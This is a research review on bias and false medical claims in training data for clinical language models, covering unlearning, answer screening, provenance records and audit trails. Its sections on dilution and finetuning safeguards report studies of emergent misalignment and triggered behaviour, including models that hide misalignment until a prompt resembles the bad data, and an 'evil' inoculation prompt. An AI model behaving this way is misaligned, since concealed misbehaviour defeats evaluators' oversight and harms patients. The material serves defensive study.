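Developers who can't label individual documents can still choose how much of the training data comes from each source. Clinical guidelines make up 0.03% of HC4's tokens. Raising their share to about 1% would mean repeating them about 30 times for each pass through the other sources. The model would learn the guidelines more thoroughly, but any outdated guideline would also be repeated about 30 times.

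The choice of sources may affect some groups more than the choice of filter does. African American Language made up 0.0009% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, which selects strictly for educational value, and 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, about 200 times as much. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep transcripts of conversation than tweets or song lyrics. But few such transcripts are available online, so a corpus drawn from the web would contain little natural speech even with a perfect filter.

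Some developers dilute bad examples with ordinary data to make them harmless, with mixed results for emergent misalignment. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) finetuned two open models on bad medical, financial or sports advice mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat data. Five of the six resulting models behaved well on unrelated questions, and the exception was Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice. In similar experiments, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that adding chat data reduced misalignment only slightly and that the subject of the bad advice mattered far more. Dilution may therefore appear to work when the bad examples would have done little harm anyway.

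The choice of ordinary examples matters too. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that interleaved harmless examples with the bad ones, in amounts from 1% to 50%, and proposes selecting examples that are especially useful for preventing misalignment. Many of the selected examples were refusals of harmful requests. General examples written by other models tended to make the finetuned model's answers less coherent.

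*Conditional misalignment* gives the strongest reason to distrust a good result after dilution. It mixed insecure computer code with helpful conversations and finetuned GPT-4o on the mixture. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when the model was told to format its answers like Python code, 25.0% were misaligned with 90% insecure code in the data, and 22.3% with only 20%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were 43.3% and 31.2%.

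Cutting the share of bad data by more than three-quarters made little difference to GPT-4o when the prompt resembled that data. Finetuning the models afterwards on as many as 10,000 good examples had the same weakness. In the fish-recipe experiment, 8.7% of the diluted model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Dilution did not reduce social bias in proportion either. Zhao and colleagues compared finetuning in which all three contributors had biased data with finetuning in which only one did. They measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, which tests how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an altered version. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and training method, one biased contributor led to a higher bias score than three, usually by about one point. But the overall effect was small. In one comparison, Llama 3 was 19.7 points from the ideal score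 before finetuning and 20.3 after finetuning on biased data alone. The results are stronger evidence that dilution doesn't help than that it makes bias worse.

For a false fact, the added text has to contradict the claim. Ordinary conversation does nothing to correct a wrong dose.

### Rewriting examples

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the group that a sentence mentions, for example by turning "He is a software developer" into "She is a software developer". *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) combined it with filtering to reduce bias concerning gender, age and religion. The study used Small Heap, a corpus of 50 million tokens from web pages, news and Wikipedia.

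The pipeline needs lists of words that identify each group. GPT-4.1 proposed 300 words at a time over 15 runs, and a person then removed unsuitable ones, such as "European" for Christians and "manager" for men. The final gender list had 142 pairs. A program counts these words and calculates a score for representation bias:

DR = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of the words − 1/M|,

where M is the number of groups and 0 means that all of them appear equally often. Small Heap contained 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones, or 72% and 28%, which gives a score of 0.216. Equal shares are a poor target for many medical subjects, but a developer can replace 1/M with each group's share of patients.

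Next, the pipeline looks for stereotypes in sentences that contain a listed word. A small language model picks out possible cases. A larger one then identifies features of the wording, such as how broadly the sentence generalises, and a formula turns these into a score from 0 to 1. The pipeline deletes sentences that score above a threshold. For gender, it removed 13,452 of 509,658 sentences (2.6%). The detector wrongly flagged many sentences and sometimes misread those that reject a stereotype.

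The last stage replaces words for the more common group. A simple version changes eligible sentences with a probability of 50%. A careful version skips sentences about politics or history, usually asks a language model to choose the new word, checks the result and stops when the groups are balanced. One person then reviewed 100 sentences for each version, counting a decision as correct if the new sentence was sound or if the program had rightly left the original alone:

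| Attribute | Version | Sentences changed | Reduction in DR | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gender | Simple | 190,000 | 44% | 40% |
| Gender | Careful | 80,000 | 63% | 77% |
| Age | Simple | 18,000 | 85% | 23% |
| Age | Careful | 1,300 | 6% | 78% |
| Religion | Simple | 6,100 | 47% | 6% |
| Religion | Careful | 1,200 | 7% | 46% |

The careful version was better on both counts for gender. For age and religion, the program could balance the groups only by writing a lot of nonsense. Görge and colleagues explain that many sentences contain "he" or "she" even though gender has nothing to do with their content, but writers rarely mention age or religion unless it is relevant.

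Gender is often relevant in medicine too. Changing "he" to "she" in a report on prostate cancer would reduce representation bias but create a false claim. The team did not test the pipeline on medical text, where it might have to leave many more sentences unchanged.

### Models finetuned on the rewritten text

Görge and colleagues then tested whether the gender version of the corpus made models less biased. They finetuned Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on it. They also finetuned copies on a similar amount of unaltered text about men and women, a comparison that many earlier studies had left out, and on an existing version of Small Heap with gender-neutral words such as "they". The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were as follows:

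| Test (ideal score) | Original model | Unaltered text | Gender-neutral text | Simple swaps | Careful swaps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RedditBias (0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.47 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| HONEST (0) | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.146 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs (0.5) | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.641 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
| BBQ (0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.155 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HellaSwag, a test of general ability (1) | 0.600 | 0.536 | 0.549 | 0.540 | 0.546 |

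Finetuning the largest model on either carefully swapped or unaltered text improved all four bias scores, and the unaltered text improved them more on every test except HONEST. Most of the apparent benefit of the swaps in that model therefore came from finetuning itself, which also lowered the model's general ability by five or six points. Across all three models and four bias tests, careful swaps beat unaltered text in only 4 of 12 comparisons.

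The rewritten text did have an effect, which the team's own test detected. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a", covering ten stereotypically female occupations and ten stereotypically male ones, 100 times each. The published scores imply the following shares of female words in the completions of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Occupations | Original model | Unaltered text | Careful swaps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
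| Stereotypically female | 71% | 60% | 74% |
| Stereotypically male | 21% | 20% | 47% |

Careful swaps brought the male occupations close to balance but moved the female ones away from it. The pipeline had replaced only male words, so the training text had more women in every occupation but no more male nurses. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of occupation was 27 points after careful swaps, compared with 40 after unaltered text. Careful swaps also reduced the gap in the smaller models, from 55 points to 30 in Qwen and from 53 to 36 in Llama 3.2. In Qwen, this may be partly because the share for female occupations had reached 95% and could hardly rise further.

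These results make it unlikely that the data had no effect on the models. The inconsistency is partly due to the benchmarks, which measure different things. Earlier research found that their results correlate poorly. HONEST, for example, measures hurtful completions, while the swaps mainly changed how often women appear. The occupation test came closest to measuring that change, and it showed the clearest effect.

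The finetuning setup probably also limited the effect. The finetuning set had 18.7 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the pretraining data. Deleting a stereotype from this set adds no examples that contradict the many copies in the pretraining data. The team also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Pretraining models from scratch on the original and rewritten text would show how much this matters, but the team considered that too expensive for models of this size.

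Görge and colleagues advise developers to start reducing bias in the pretraining data where they can and to continue at every later stage. A hospital that adapts another company's model cannot change the pretraining data, so it can reduce bias only at the later stages.

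## Correcting a model that has already learned a false claim

A hospital that adapts another company's model inherits false claims as well as bias from the pretraining data. Developers who would rather correct the finished model than the corpus can try to delete a false claim from the model's parameters, or screen its answers for errors before they reach users. When they finetune a model, they can also change the training so that bad examples do less damage.

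### Deleting a single claim

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds or repeats particular content. Researchers developed it mainly for private data, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan tested it on scientific claims in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (August 2026). They illustrate the need for it with an example of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeating findings that later research had superseded. The research they cite as invalidated includes a 2006 paper that blamed memory loss on a particular form of amyloid-beta, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease.

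The team had GPT-5 extract the main claims from papers in Dolma, the open corpus used to train OLMo models. This produced 170 claims from computer science papers, 127 from medical papers and 141 from retracted papers. GPT-5 then wrote eight questions about each claim, in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, filling a blank, and judging whether a reason explains an assertion. The team kept only questions that OLMo already answered correctly or nearly so. It divided them into two sets that covered the same claims in different words, used one set for unlearning and tested the model on both. If unlearning had removed the claim itself, the model should fail both sets.

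One of the methods, gradient difference, reverses ordinary training for the unwanted answers. Each step changes the parameters θ to

θ′ = θ + η [w(f) ∇L(forget) − w(r) ∇L(retain)],

where η sets the size of the step, L(forget) is the loss on the answers to remove, L(retain) is the loss on answers to keep, and the two weights w balance them. The first term in the brackets makes the unwanted answers less likely, and the second keeps the others likely.

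The push against an unwanted answer never weakens in this method, which can wreck a model if training goes on too long. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake by minimising

(2/β) log [1 + (p/p₀)^β].

Here p is the probability that the model now gives the unwanted answer, and p₀ is the original probability. With β = 0.3, the value the team used, the push falls to about 40% of its initial strength once the answer has become 100 times less likely.

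NPO's comparison with the original model was not enough on its own to preserve OLMo's general performance. When the team used NPO on the computer science claims without answers to retain, OLMo's score on the MMLU exam fell from 58.8% to 39.4% with one question set and 27.7% with the other, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With retained answers, it stayed above 57%. The team also tested a simpler form of NPO that drops the comparison, with and without retained answers, bringing the total to five methods.

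The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers after unlearning claims from retracted papers with the first question set. The last two columns measure damage to other knowledge. The related papers are ones that the retracted papers cite.

| Model | Method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | Claims from related papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
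| OLMo-3-7B | None | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Gradient difference | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | NPO with retained answers | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gradient difference | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | NPO with retained answers | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |

Gradient difference halved OLMo's score on the questions used for unlearning, but the model usually still gave the old claim when the question was reworded. With NPO, Llama usually stopped giving the old claim under either wording, but its MMLU score fell by nearly 14 points. Its score of 12.8% on the questions about the claims is also suspiciously low. Most of these questions list their possible answers, so a model that had never been trained on the claims should get roughly a quarter or more right by guessing. The lower score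 suggests that training had steered Llama away from the right answers or stopped it from answering in the required form.

A model trained to forget a claim may instead learn to answer "false" to true-or-false questions. After unlearning with gradient difference on the first set of computer science questions, OLMo got 68 of that set's 101 true-or-false questions wrong, but none of the 101 in the second set. In the published sample, one true-or-false question states the claim correctly and the other misstates it. If the team put the correct statements in the first set and the misstatements in the second, a model that had only learned to answer "false" would produce this pattern.

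Unlearning also damaged knowledge of how facts relate. The same OLMo model failed 94 of 152 assertion-and-reason questions about other content in the same papers. A common error was to judge both statements correctly but miss that one explained the other. This resembles Tian and Rizoiu's finding that training a model on a correct fact can restore the fact but not the decisions that depend on it.

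In most of the experiments, forgetting spread to the second question set more often when the claim came from a paper with few citations. Paul and colleagues suggest that claims from well-cited papers recur throughout the literature, so the model has learned them from many texts. If they are right, unlearning works worst on influential errors, which do the most harm. Some claims may not be stored at all. One sample claim is that finetuning a multilingual model on English job titles improves its results in English and worsens them in other languages. A model could work that out from general knowledge, so there would be no single memory to delete.

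The experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and left out methods that look for a claim in a model's internal activity and change it there. In a test with 50 open-ended questions, gradient difference made the target answers less likely, but the team did not report whether OLMo still gave them.

Even perfect unlearning would solve only part of the problem. Removing an old dose from a model does not add the new one. A doctor who asks about a retracted trial needs to know that the journal retracted it, and a model cannot provide that information if unlearning has removed every trace of the trial.

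### Screening the answers

A screen leaves the false claim in the model and is meant to catch it in the model's answers. The tool that Alber and colleagues built checks answers against a knowledge graph, using a kind of lookup that Ji and colleagues also used. Suppose a model writes that metformin treats type 2 diabetes and is safe in severe kidney failure. A program of this kind would extract two relations, "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes" and "metformin – safe in – severe kidney failure". The first would match the graph, but the graph would list severe kidney failure as a reason not to give the drug, so the program would flag the answer.

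The relations in the graph are fixed, so the same extracted claim gets the same verdict every time, whereas language models are less consistent. Artsi and colleagues describe a study that gave real patients' medication lists to GPT-4 and to three established drug databases. The standard method, which relied on the databases, found 280 clinically relevant interactions. GPT-4 found 80 and sometimes gave different answers to the same query. A lookup can therefore supply knowledge of well-documented relations that the model lacks.

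Alber's screen caught 91.9% of harmful content with an F1 score of 85.7%, which means about one in five of its alarms was false. As with detectors for training text, that share would be higher in a working hospital, where harmful answers are probably rarer than in the test.

Knowledge graphs handle new findings poorly because many are snapshots that nobody updates continuously. When an answer contains a relation that the graph lacks, the program must either flag it, which penalises correct statements about new drugs, or let it pass, which admits invented ones. Outdated relations cause a worse problem. If the graph still contains last year's recommendation, the program will approve the outdated answer and may flag the current one. Correcting the graph is simpler than unlearning, since an editor can change one entry and see exactly what changed.

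Advice that depends on the patient is harder still. A graph can record that a drug treats a disease, but the right dose may depend on the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, class medication guidance for patients as high-stakes, partly because the model may lack such details, and want clinicians involved. Abbreviations can also cause extraction errors. Artsi and colleagues point out that "OD" means once daily in Britain but the right eye in North America.

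A screen that checks only the answer also cannot detect what the answer leaves out. The drug databases started from the patient's medication list, so they found interactions that GPT-4 missed. Artsi and colleagues cite another study in which 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits omitted clinically relevant information. Some of the summaries included invented details, such as a headache where the record had been blacked out. Because headache is a valid medical concept, only a comparison with the patient's record would expose the error.

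NYU Langone, the hospital system that announced Alber's results, said its researchers were still developing ways to reduce this harm. The published figures suggest that the approach can work, but they do not measure how many patients it would protect in practice.

### Limiting the damage during finetuning

Developers who are about to finetune a model can act earlier. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares several safeguards against emergent misalignment, the wider misbehaviour that can follow finetuning on bad examples from one subject. The researchers finetuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law, security or computer code. They wanted each safeguard to prevent misbehaviour on general questions while letting the model learn what the finetuning data taught, even when that was bad advice. Companies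 that sell finetuning have reason to want safeguards that allow this learning, because customers will not pay for a service that stops models from learning unusual tasks.

The simplest safeguard penalises drift from the original model. Training minimises

L = L(data) + λD,

where L(data) is the usual loss and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities for each next token have moved from the original's. A larger λ holds the model closer to where it started. The team used 0.1. A similar penalty on changes in the model's internal activity had almost no effect on misbehaviour.

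Two other safeguards steer the model towards bad behaviour during training and are removed afterwards. One adds a direction associated with "evil" to the model's internal activity. The other, called inoculation prompting, puts the instruction "You are an evil, malicious assistant" before each training example. Both already make the bad answers likely, so training has less need to change the parameters to produce them.

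The remaining approach mixes harmless conversations into the finetuning data, equal to 5% of it in the main tests. Random conversations helped, but the team got better results by choosing those with the highest score

s = [L(bad) − L(original)] / [L(original) + ε].

L(original) is the original model's loss on a conversation, L(bad) is the average loss of several models finetuned on bad advice in other subjects, and ε stops conversations with a tiny original loss from dominating the ranking. If the original model's loss is 1.0 and the misaligned models' average is 1.5, the score is about 0.5. A conversation that both kinds of model predict equally well scores 0 and would do little to keep the model from becoming misaligned. The team also removed refusals, which had made answers to general questions less coherent.

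For the medical data, the percentages of misaligned answers were as follows:

| Safeguard | 7B model, general questions | 7B model, medical questions | 32B model, general questions | 32B model, medical questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19.8 | 51.7 | 35.4 | 64.3 |
| Penalty on drift | 1.6 | 35.8 | 2.5 | 37.7 |
| "Evil" direction | 0.2 | 29.7 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8 | 52.5 | 5.8 | 44.6 |
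| Random harmless data | 4.4 | 52.0 | 11.3 | 59.1 |
| Selected harmless data | 1.5 | 52.4 | 7.9 | 59.2 |

The researchers conclude that no method is perfect yet, although selected data came close in the smaller model. Across the four subjects, it cut misbehaviour on general questions by an average of 94% and kept the narrow behaviour almost intact. In the larger model, the average reduction was about 87%, and adding more selected data increased it. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

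For a hospital worried about false claims, a high rate of misaligned answers to medical questions should count as a failure, because a safeguard that keeps the narrow behaviour also keeps the bad medical advice. The 7B model with selected data still gave misaligned answers to more than half of the medical questions. The safeguard stopped the damage from spreading to other subjects but did not correct what the model had learned about medicine.

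The drift penalty reduced bad medical advice, but it penalises drift whether the new lesson is false or true. In a test with arithmetic symbols whose meanings the researchers had swapped, ordinary finetuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the penalised model reached at most 1%. Learning a new treatment guideline also requires a model to depart from what it learned before. The penalty may do less harm on realistic tasks, since models finetuned to answer questions in Faroese scored slightly higher with it (44.6%) than without it (41.6%).

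The "evil" direction failed badly when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of example answers. This training normally raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%, but with the direction added at the strength used in the other tests, accuracy fell to 38%. Inoculation prompting and harmless data caused no such loss.

These safeguards may also hide misbehaviour instead of preventing it. There were only eight general questions, each asked in three formats, which could easily miss the kind of hidden misbehaviour that *Conditional misalignment* found in diluted models. According to earlier work that the researchers cite, a little more finetuning without the drift penalty is also enough for the misbehaviour to spread again.

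### What each remedy costs and who can use it

The computing costs are modest. Paul and colleagues ran their unlearning experiments on a single high-end graphics processor and spent about $37 on the GPT-5 calls that built their question sets. Finding the claims is the larger task. Gracia estimated that a corpus of papers like the one behind Dolma contains about 12,000 retracted papers. The unlearning test drew 141 claims from 91 papers. At that rate, there would be about 19,000 claims to remove, and nobody has shown that a model would still work properly after so many deletions. Someone would also have to decide which of those claims were false.

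The finetuning safeguards add little to the cost of a training run. The drift penalty and the inoculation prompt add almost nothing, and calculating the "evil" direction took less than an hour on one processor. Adding 5% more data makes training about 5% longer. Scoring the conversations is a one-time expense that a provider can spread over many customers. A screen has a running cost because it must check every answer and staff must deal with the alarms.

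For most organisations, access to the model limits the choice of remedy more than price does. Artsi and colleagues describe three choices for a hospital: license a ready-made cloud model, finetune an open model on its own computers, or buy access to a commercial model built for a particular task. A hospital with an open model can use all of the remedies. If it finetunes a closed model through the provider's service, it controls only the training examples. It can then mix in harmless conversations and perhaps add an inoculation prompt, but it must ask the provider to apply a drift penalty or unlearning.

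A hospital or law firm that only rents access to a model cannot change it. It can still screen the answers and put current guidelines or statutes in the prompt, labelled with dates and versions. Adding such texts helped most of the models in Gracia's test with EU law. Patil and colleagues warn that users must check whether the retrieved sources are current and whether the answer represents them faithfully. For risky uses, they recommend a silent trial in which the system handles real cases but nobody sees its output until staff have evaluated it.

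A vendor can also change a rented model without warning, and the new version may repeat an error that an earlier version had stopped making. Vendors often do not disclose the training data or the exact version in use. Patil and colleagues advise researchers who evaluate such models to record the version name and the dates of use, and to keep transcripts or a fixed sample of answers where possible. A hospital that did the same could put its old questions, including reworded ones, to each new version and compare the answers.

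## Records kept by those who build datasets and models

A hospital that rents a language model can ask each new version the same questions to see whether an answer has changed, but this won't show whether the vendor added a guideline, dropped a source or finetuned the model on something else. To find that out, the hospital needs data provenance, the record of where the training text came from, under what terms, and what people did to it. Apart from the public training summary that EU law requires, developers keep most such records voluntarily.

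### What the records contain

Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, trace the main forms. Each suits a different question:

| Record | Introduced | Main contents | A question it helps with |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Data statement | 2018 | Who wrote and labelled the text, and why the developers chose it | Does the language resemble that of our patients? |
| Datasheet | 2018 | The dataset's purpose, composition, collection, processing, uses and maintenance | How did people make it, and what is it unsuitable for? |
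| Model card | 2019 | A model's intended uses, test results and limitations | How well does the model work, and for whom? |
| Data card | 2022 | A structured summary of a dataset for readers with different expertise | What should we know before using it? |
| Croissant file | 2024 | A description of the dataset that software can read | Can a program find, load and compare datasets? |

Most of these records are prose documents. A developer looking for clinical datasets collected after 2023 and licensed for commercial use would have to read them one by one. A program could run the same search on Croissant files, if their makers had filled in the dates and licences.

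MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released Croissant, a format for describing datasets, in March 2024. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes its four parts: general facts such as the licence and creators, a list of files, the structure of the data inside them, and details for machine learning, such as which examples are for training or testing. Arda and colleagues count 30 fields in the current version, 20 of which concern responsible use, including known biases, the period of collection and the demographics of the people who labelled the data. Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, also lets software read a dataset's history and the conditions on its use.

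### How often people fill them in

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the web pages of 100 popular datasets against a list based mainly on datasheets. Very few pages had more than half of the listed information. Only 19 gave the period of collection, 3 mentioned possible biases or offensive content, and 2 named uses to avoid. None listed corrections to the dataset, so a user could not have learned from the page that someone had found an error.

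The form each website provides for describing datasets made a large difference to what was recorded. Hugging Face and the UC Irvine repository have a place for links to papers that use a dataset, and at least 92% of their pages had such links. Kaggle and OpenML had no such place, and none of their pages had the links.

Arda and colleagues examined 602 papers that introduce datasets, most of them popular on Hugging Face. On average, the papers contained the information for 19.2 of Croissant's 30 fields. In 88 papers whose entries people had checked, the coverage of some fields was as follows:

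| Information | Papers that give it (of 88) |
|---|---:|
| Intended uses | 88 |
| Limitations | 85 |
| Cleaning and other processing | 84 |
| Biases | 68 |
| Demographics of the people who labelled the data | 38 |
| Personal or sensitive information | 26 |
| Period of collection | 24 |
| Licence | 22 |
| Missing data | 11 |

The papers were far more likely to discuss bias than the web pages in the earlier study, but papers have more room, so this is weak evidence that practice has improved. Some authors may have put the licence on the dataset's web page instead of in the paper. In medicine, omitting the period of collection is more serious than omitting the licence, because a reader who doesn't know when the text was written can't tell which guidelines it reflects.

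Models have less complete records than datasets. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to turn the public information about 97,940 models into "bills of materials", which are lists of components. Only 39% of these named any training dataset, and 17% gave technical limitations. Nearly all had a "description", but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text. The software found no statement of intended use for any model, but this is probably a fault in the software, since model cards often include one.

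Documentation was better where the developers had published research. Limitations were documented for 49% of models with a cited paper and a named dataset, compared with 7% of models with neither. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) similarly reports that cards are more complete for popular models and datasets, and less complete for datasets labelled by crowdworkers. A hospital considering an obscure medical model should therefore expect less information than these averages suggest.

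### Filling them in automatically

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, now requires Croissant files with the responsible-use fields for new datasets, which gives authors a reason to automate filling them in. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that extract the entries from a paper. The best scored 0.71 out of 1 and left only 2.4% of the documented responsible-use fields empty. On licences, however, no ranked system scored above 0.59. In the drafts that people checked, incomplete entries were the most common error, and invented entries made up about a tenth of the errors.

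Al Attrach and colleagues built a tool that reads data files and describes their contents, including each column's name and type. It runs on the hospital's own computers, which matters because privacy rules often forbid uploading patient records to a public site. It can describe hundreds of files from MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records, in under a minute. The tool can detect that a column contains dates, but the developers still have to explain which patients are missing and why.

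Automated tools can quickly fill in the easy fields and make the record look thorough. An AI system that reads a paper can only repeat what the paper's authors disclosed, and neither kind of tool checks whether the medical statements in the data are true.

### Missing and wrong licences

Even a simple field, such as a dataset's licence, can be missing or wrong. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets used for finetuning. The group reported that, on popular hosting sites, more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50%. One reason is that developers combine datasets into new collections and upload them again, losing or replacing the original terms.

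The copying that leaves a dataset with the wrong licence can also separate a text from its date, its source or a warning about its quality. The group traced datasets back to their original publications to recover the licence terms, which takes much more work than reading the label.

The group later extended its audits to speech and video. Licence labels are now common on popular models. Erfan and colleagues found one for 73% of the models in their sample, but they did not check whether the licences were correct, and the figure does not cover datasets.

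### A scheme for clinical models

General-purpose forms leave out much that matters in hospital text. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, January 2026) proposes TeMLM, a set of linked records for clinical models. The set consists of a datasheet, a model card and a log of what happened between collecting the data and releasing the model.

The datasheet describes the period the notes cover, the types of note and the patient population. It also describes how the team removed patients' identities and checked the result, and how often the people who labelled the notes agreed. Developers must also explain missing information, because gaps in medical records are rarely random. If many notes lack a patient's smoking status, for example, doctors may have asked about smoking only when patients had breathing problems. The model card states which decisions the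 model may inform, which it must never make alone, how it performs for different groups, and when the team will update it.

The log connects these documents to recorded events. When a team extracts notes from a hospital system, the log stores the query, the time, the filters and a hash of the resulting file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character almost certainly changes the code. Removing names produces a new file with its own hash, as does each later step. The entry for the training run records the settings, the version of the code and the resulting model. A reviewer can then trace the released model back to the original query. If someone changes the cleaning program but not the datasheet, the hashes no longer match.

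Outsiders can inspect part of this without seeing patients' records. The team publishes the hashes and summary statistics, and keeps the detailed logs inside the hospital for auditors with permission.

TeMLM measures completeness as

C = (mandatory fields with an entry and a version stamp) / (all mandatory fields),

and recommends that a team release nothing until C reaches 1. Tracking C from version to version shows when a team has stopped keeping its documents up to date. But if 49 of 50 fields are full, C is 0.98 even when the missing one is the population covered. Imanov and colleagues therefore ask teams to publish a list of the missing fields as well.

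They also worry about "transparency theater", meaning detailed documentation that is "not verified, not updated, or disconnected from the actual training run". To prevent this, they propose tying each statement to a logged event and requiring measurements before release. One measurement is the share of test notes that closely resemble a training note, since a model can score well on those by memorising the training notes.

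These measures address outdated and disconnected documents better than false ones. The completeness score, C, counts whether a field has an entry, so a wrong entry scores as well as a correct one. The scheme's demonstration uses 498,000 invented notes, and the results for its example model are placeholders, which the team labels as such. A card containing them could still score 1. The paper also gives the same four near-duplicate percentages twice, once as shares of the training notes and once as shares of the test notes. At the strictest setting, 0.2% would mean about 700 notes in the first case and 150 in the second.

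The mandatory fields that Imanov and colleagues list also include little about medical accuracy. They cover privacy, labels, duplicates and missing data, but not outdated doses in the notes or retracted papers in the corpus. A team that adopted the scheme for a corpus of medical literature would have to add such checks. Imanov and colleagues did not test whether reviewers find more problems when they have these records, and they leave that to future work.

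### Audit trails

A log is weak evidence if its owner can quietly edit it after something goes wrong. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe one that makes such edits detectable. Each entry contains a hash calculated from its own contents and the hash before it:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1)),

where H is the hash function. If someone later changes entry 3, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 4. An auditor can recalculate the whole chain to find the break.

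The trail records people's decisions alongside technical events. Ojewale and colleagues describe a scenario in which a hospital uses a model to draft visit notes and several patients then receive late follow-up for abnormal test results. Investigators need to know which version was running, what text it had been finetuned on, when staff changed its instructions, and who approved its use in more clinics. This information is now often scattered across emails, settings files and the vendor's documents. A trail puts it in order, though the team accepts that the order of events does not prove cause. Investigators would still have to read the patients' charts to find out whether the model had left out the follow-up.

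Someone who controls the entire log could still defeat a chain of hashes by rewriting the log from the altered entry onwards and recalculating every hash, unless the owner has regularly given the latest hash to an outside party. The chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, such as a developer secretly finetuning a model on extra data.

### Proving which data a finetuning run used

Cryptography can close the second gap for some finetuning runs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires the developer to commit to the approved dataset before training and then prove that the run used no other data.

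The developer calculates a hash for each example together with its source, licence and processing history. A program combines these hashes in pairs and repeats the process with the results until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. The developer publishes the root, along with hashes of the starting model and the training rules. Changing any example would change the root. To show that one example belongs to a set of 6,000, the developer needs to supply only about 13 other hashes.

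For each training step, the developer produces a proof that the examples came from the fixed dataset and that the parameters changed according to the stated rules, within a small numerical tolerance. The proofs are zero-knowledge, so a checker can verify them without seeing the examples. A program then combines them into a single proof that covers every step from the starting model to the finished one, and an unlogged training run would leave a gap in that proof.

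The method can also enforce limits on the mixture. If the developer has labelled each example with a category, the proof can establish that

examples used from category b ≤ limit for category b

in every pass through the data. A developer could promise, for instance, that no single hospital supplied more than a fifth of the examples, which would limit one source of representation bias.

Akgül and colleagues report that proving one training step took 17 to 31 seconds, while checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. With 64 examples per step, one pass through 6,000 examples would need 94 steps and 26 to 49 minutes of proving. At the same speed, a pass through HC4's 89 billion tokens would take four to eight months if one machine proved the steps in sequence. The method is also designed mainly for LoRA and similar finetuning techniques, so it is poorly suited to pretraining.

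A valid proof shows that the finished parameters came from a particular starting model, by the stated method, using only examples in the fixed dataset, but not that those examples are true, current or representative. If the approved dataset consists of 6,000 wrong answers about medicines, training on it by the stated method will still produce a valid proof.

The proof also does not check whether the labels are correct. If the developer has copied a wrong licence or assigned a note to the wrong hospital, the proof will confirm that the run obeyed the rules for the wrong label. It does not cover the text used to train the starting model, which may already contain false claims. A customer who only rents access has no parameters to compare with the proof, so the customer must trust that the vendor is running the model the proof describes.

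### A record for a finetuned clinical model

Much of what a hospital needs would fit on a page. The following record describes an invented model that answers questions about medicines on adult wards, and all its figures are invented too:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Name and exact version; its developer has not disclosed the pretraining text |
| Finetuning data | 6,000 questions and answers: 4,200 based on national guidelines, 1,800 on staff queries at two English hospitals, January 2023 to June 2026 |
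| Who wrote the answers | Pharmacists wrote 4,800; a named language model drafted 1,200, which pharmacists then edited |
| Patients in the staff queries | 54% women; 38% aged over 75; ethnicity known for 71%; no children or pregnant women |
| Filtering | Removed 140 queries as abusive or unclear, including 9% of those from patients who needed an interpreter and 2% of the rest |
| Currency | Guidelines and retractions last checked on 1 September 2026; each answer carries the version of its guideline |
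| Accuracy of the data | Two pharmacists checked 300 random answers and found 6 wrong |
| Accuracy of the model | 91% of 400 new questions correct, against 88% for the starting model; results for each age group and sex attached |
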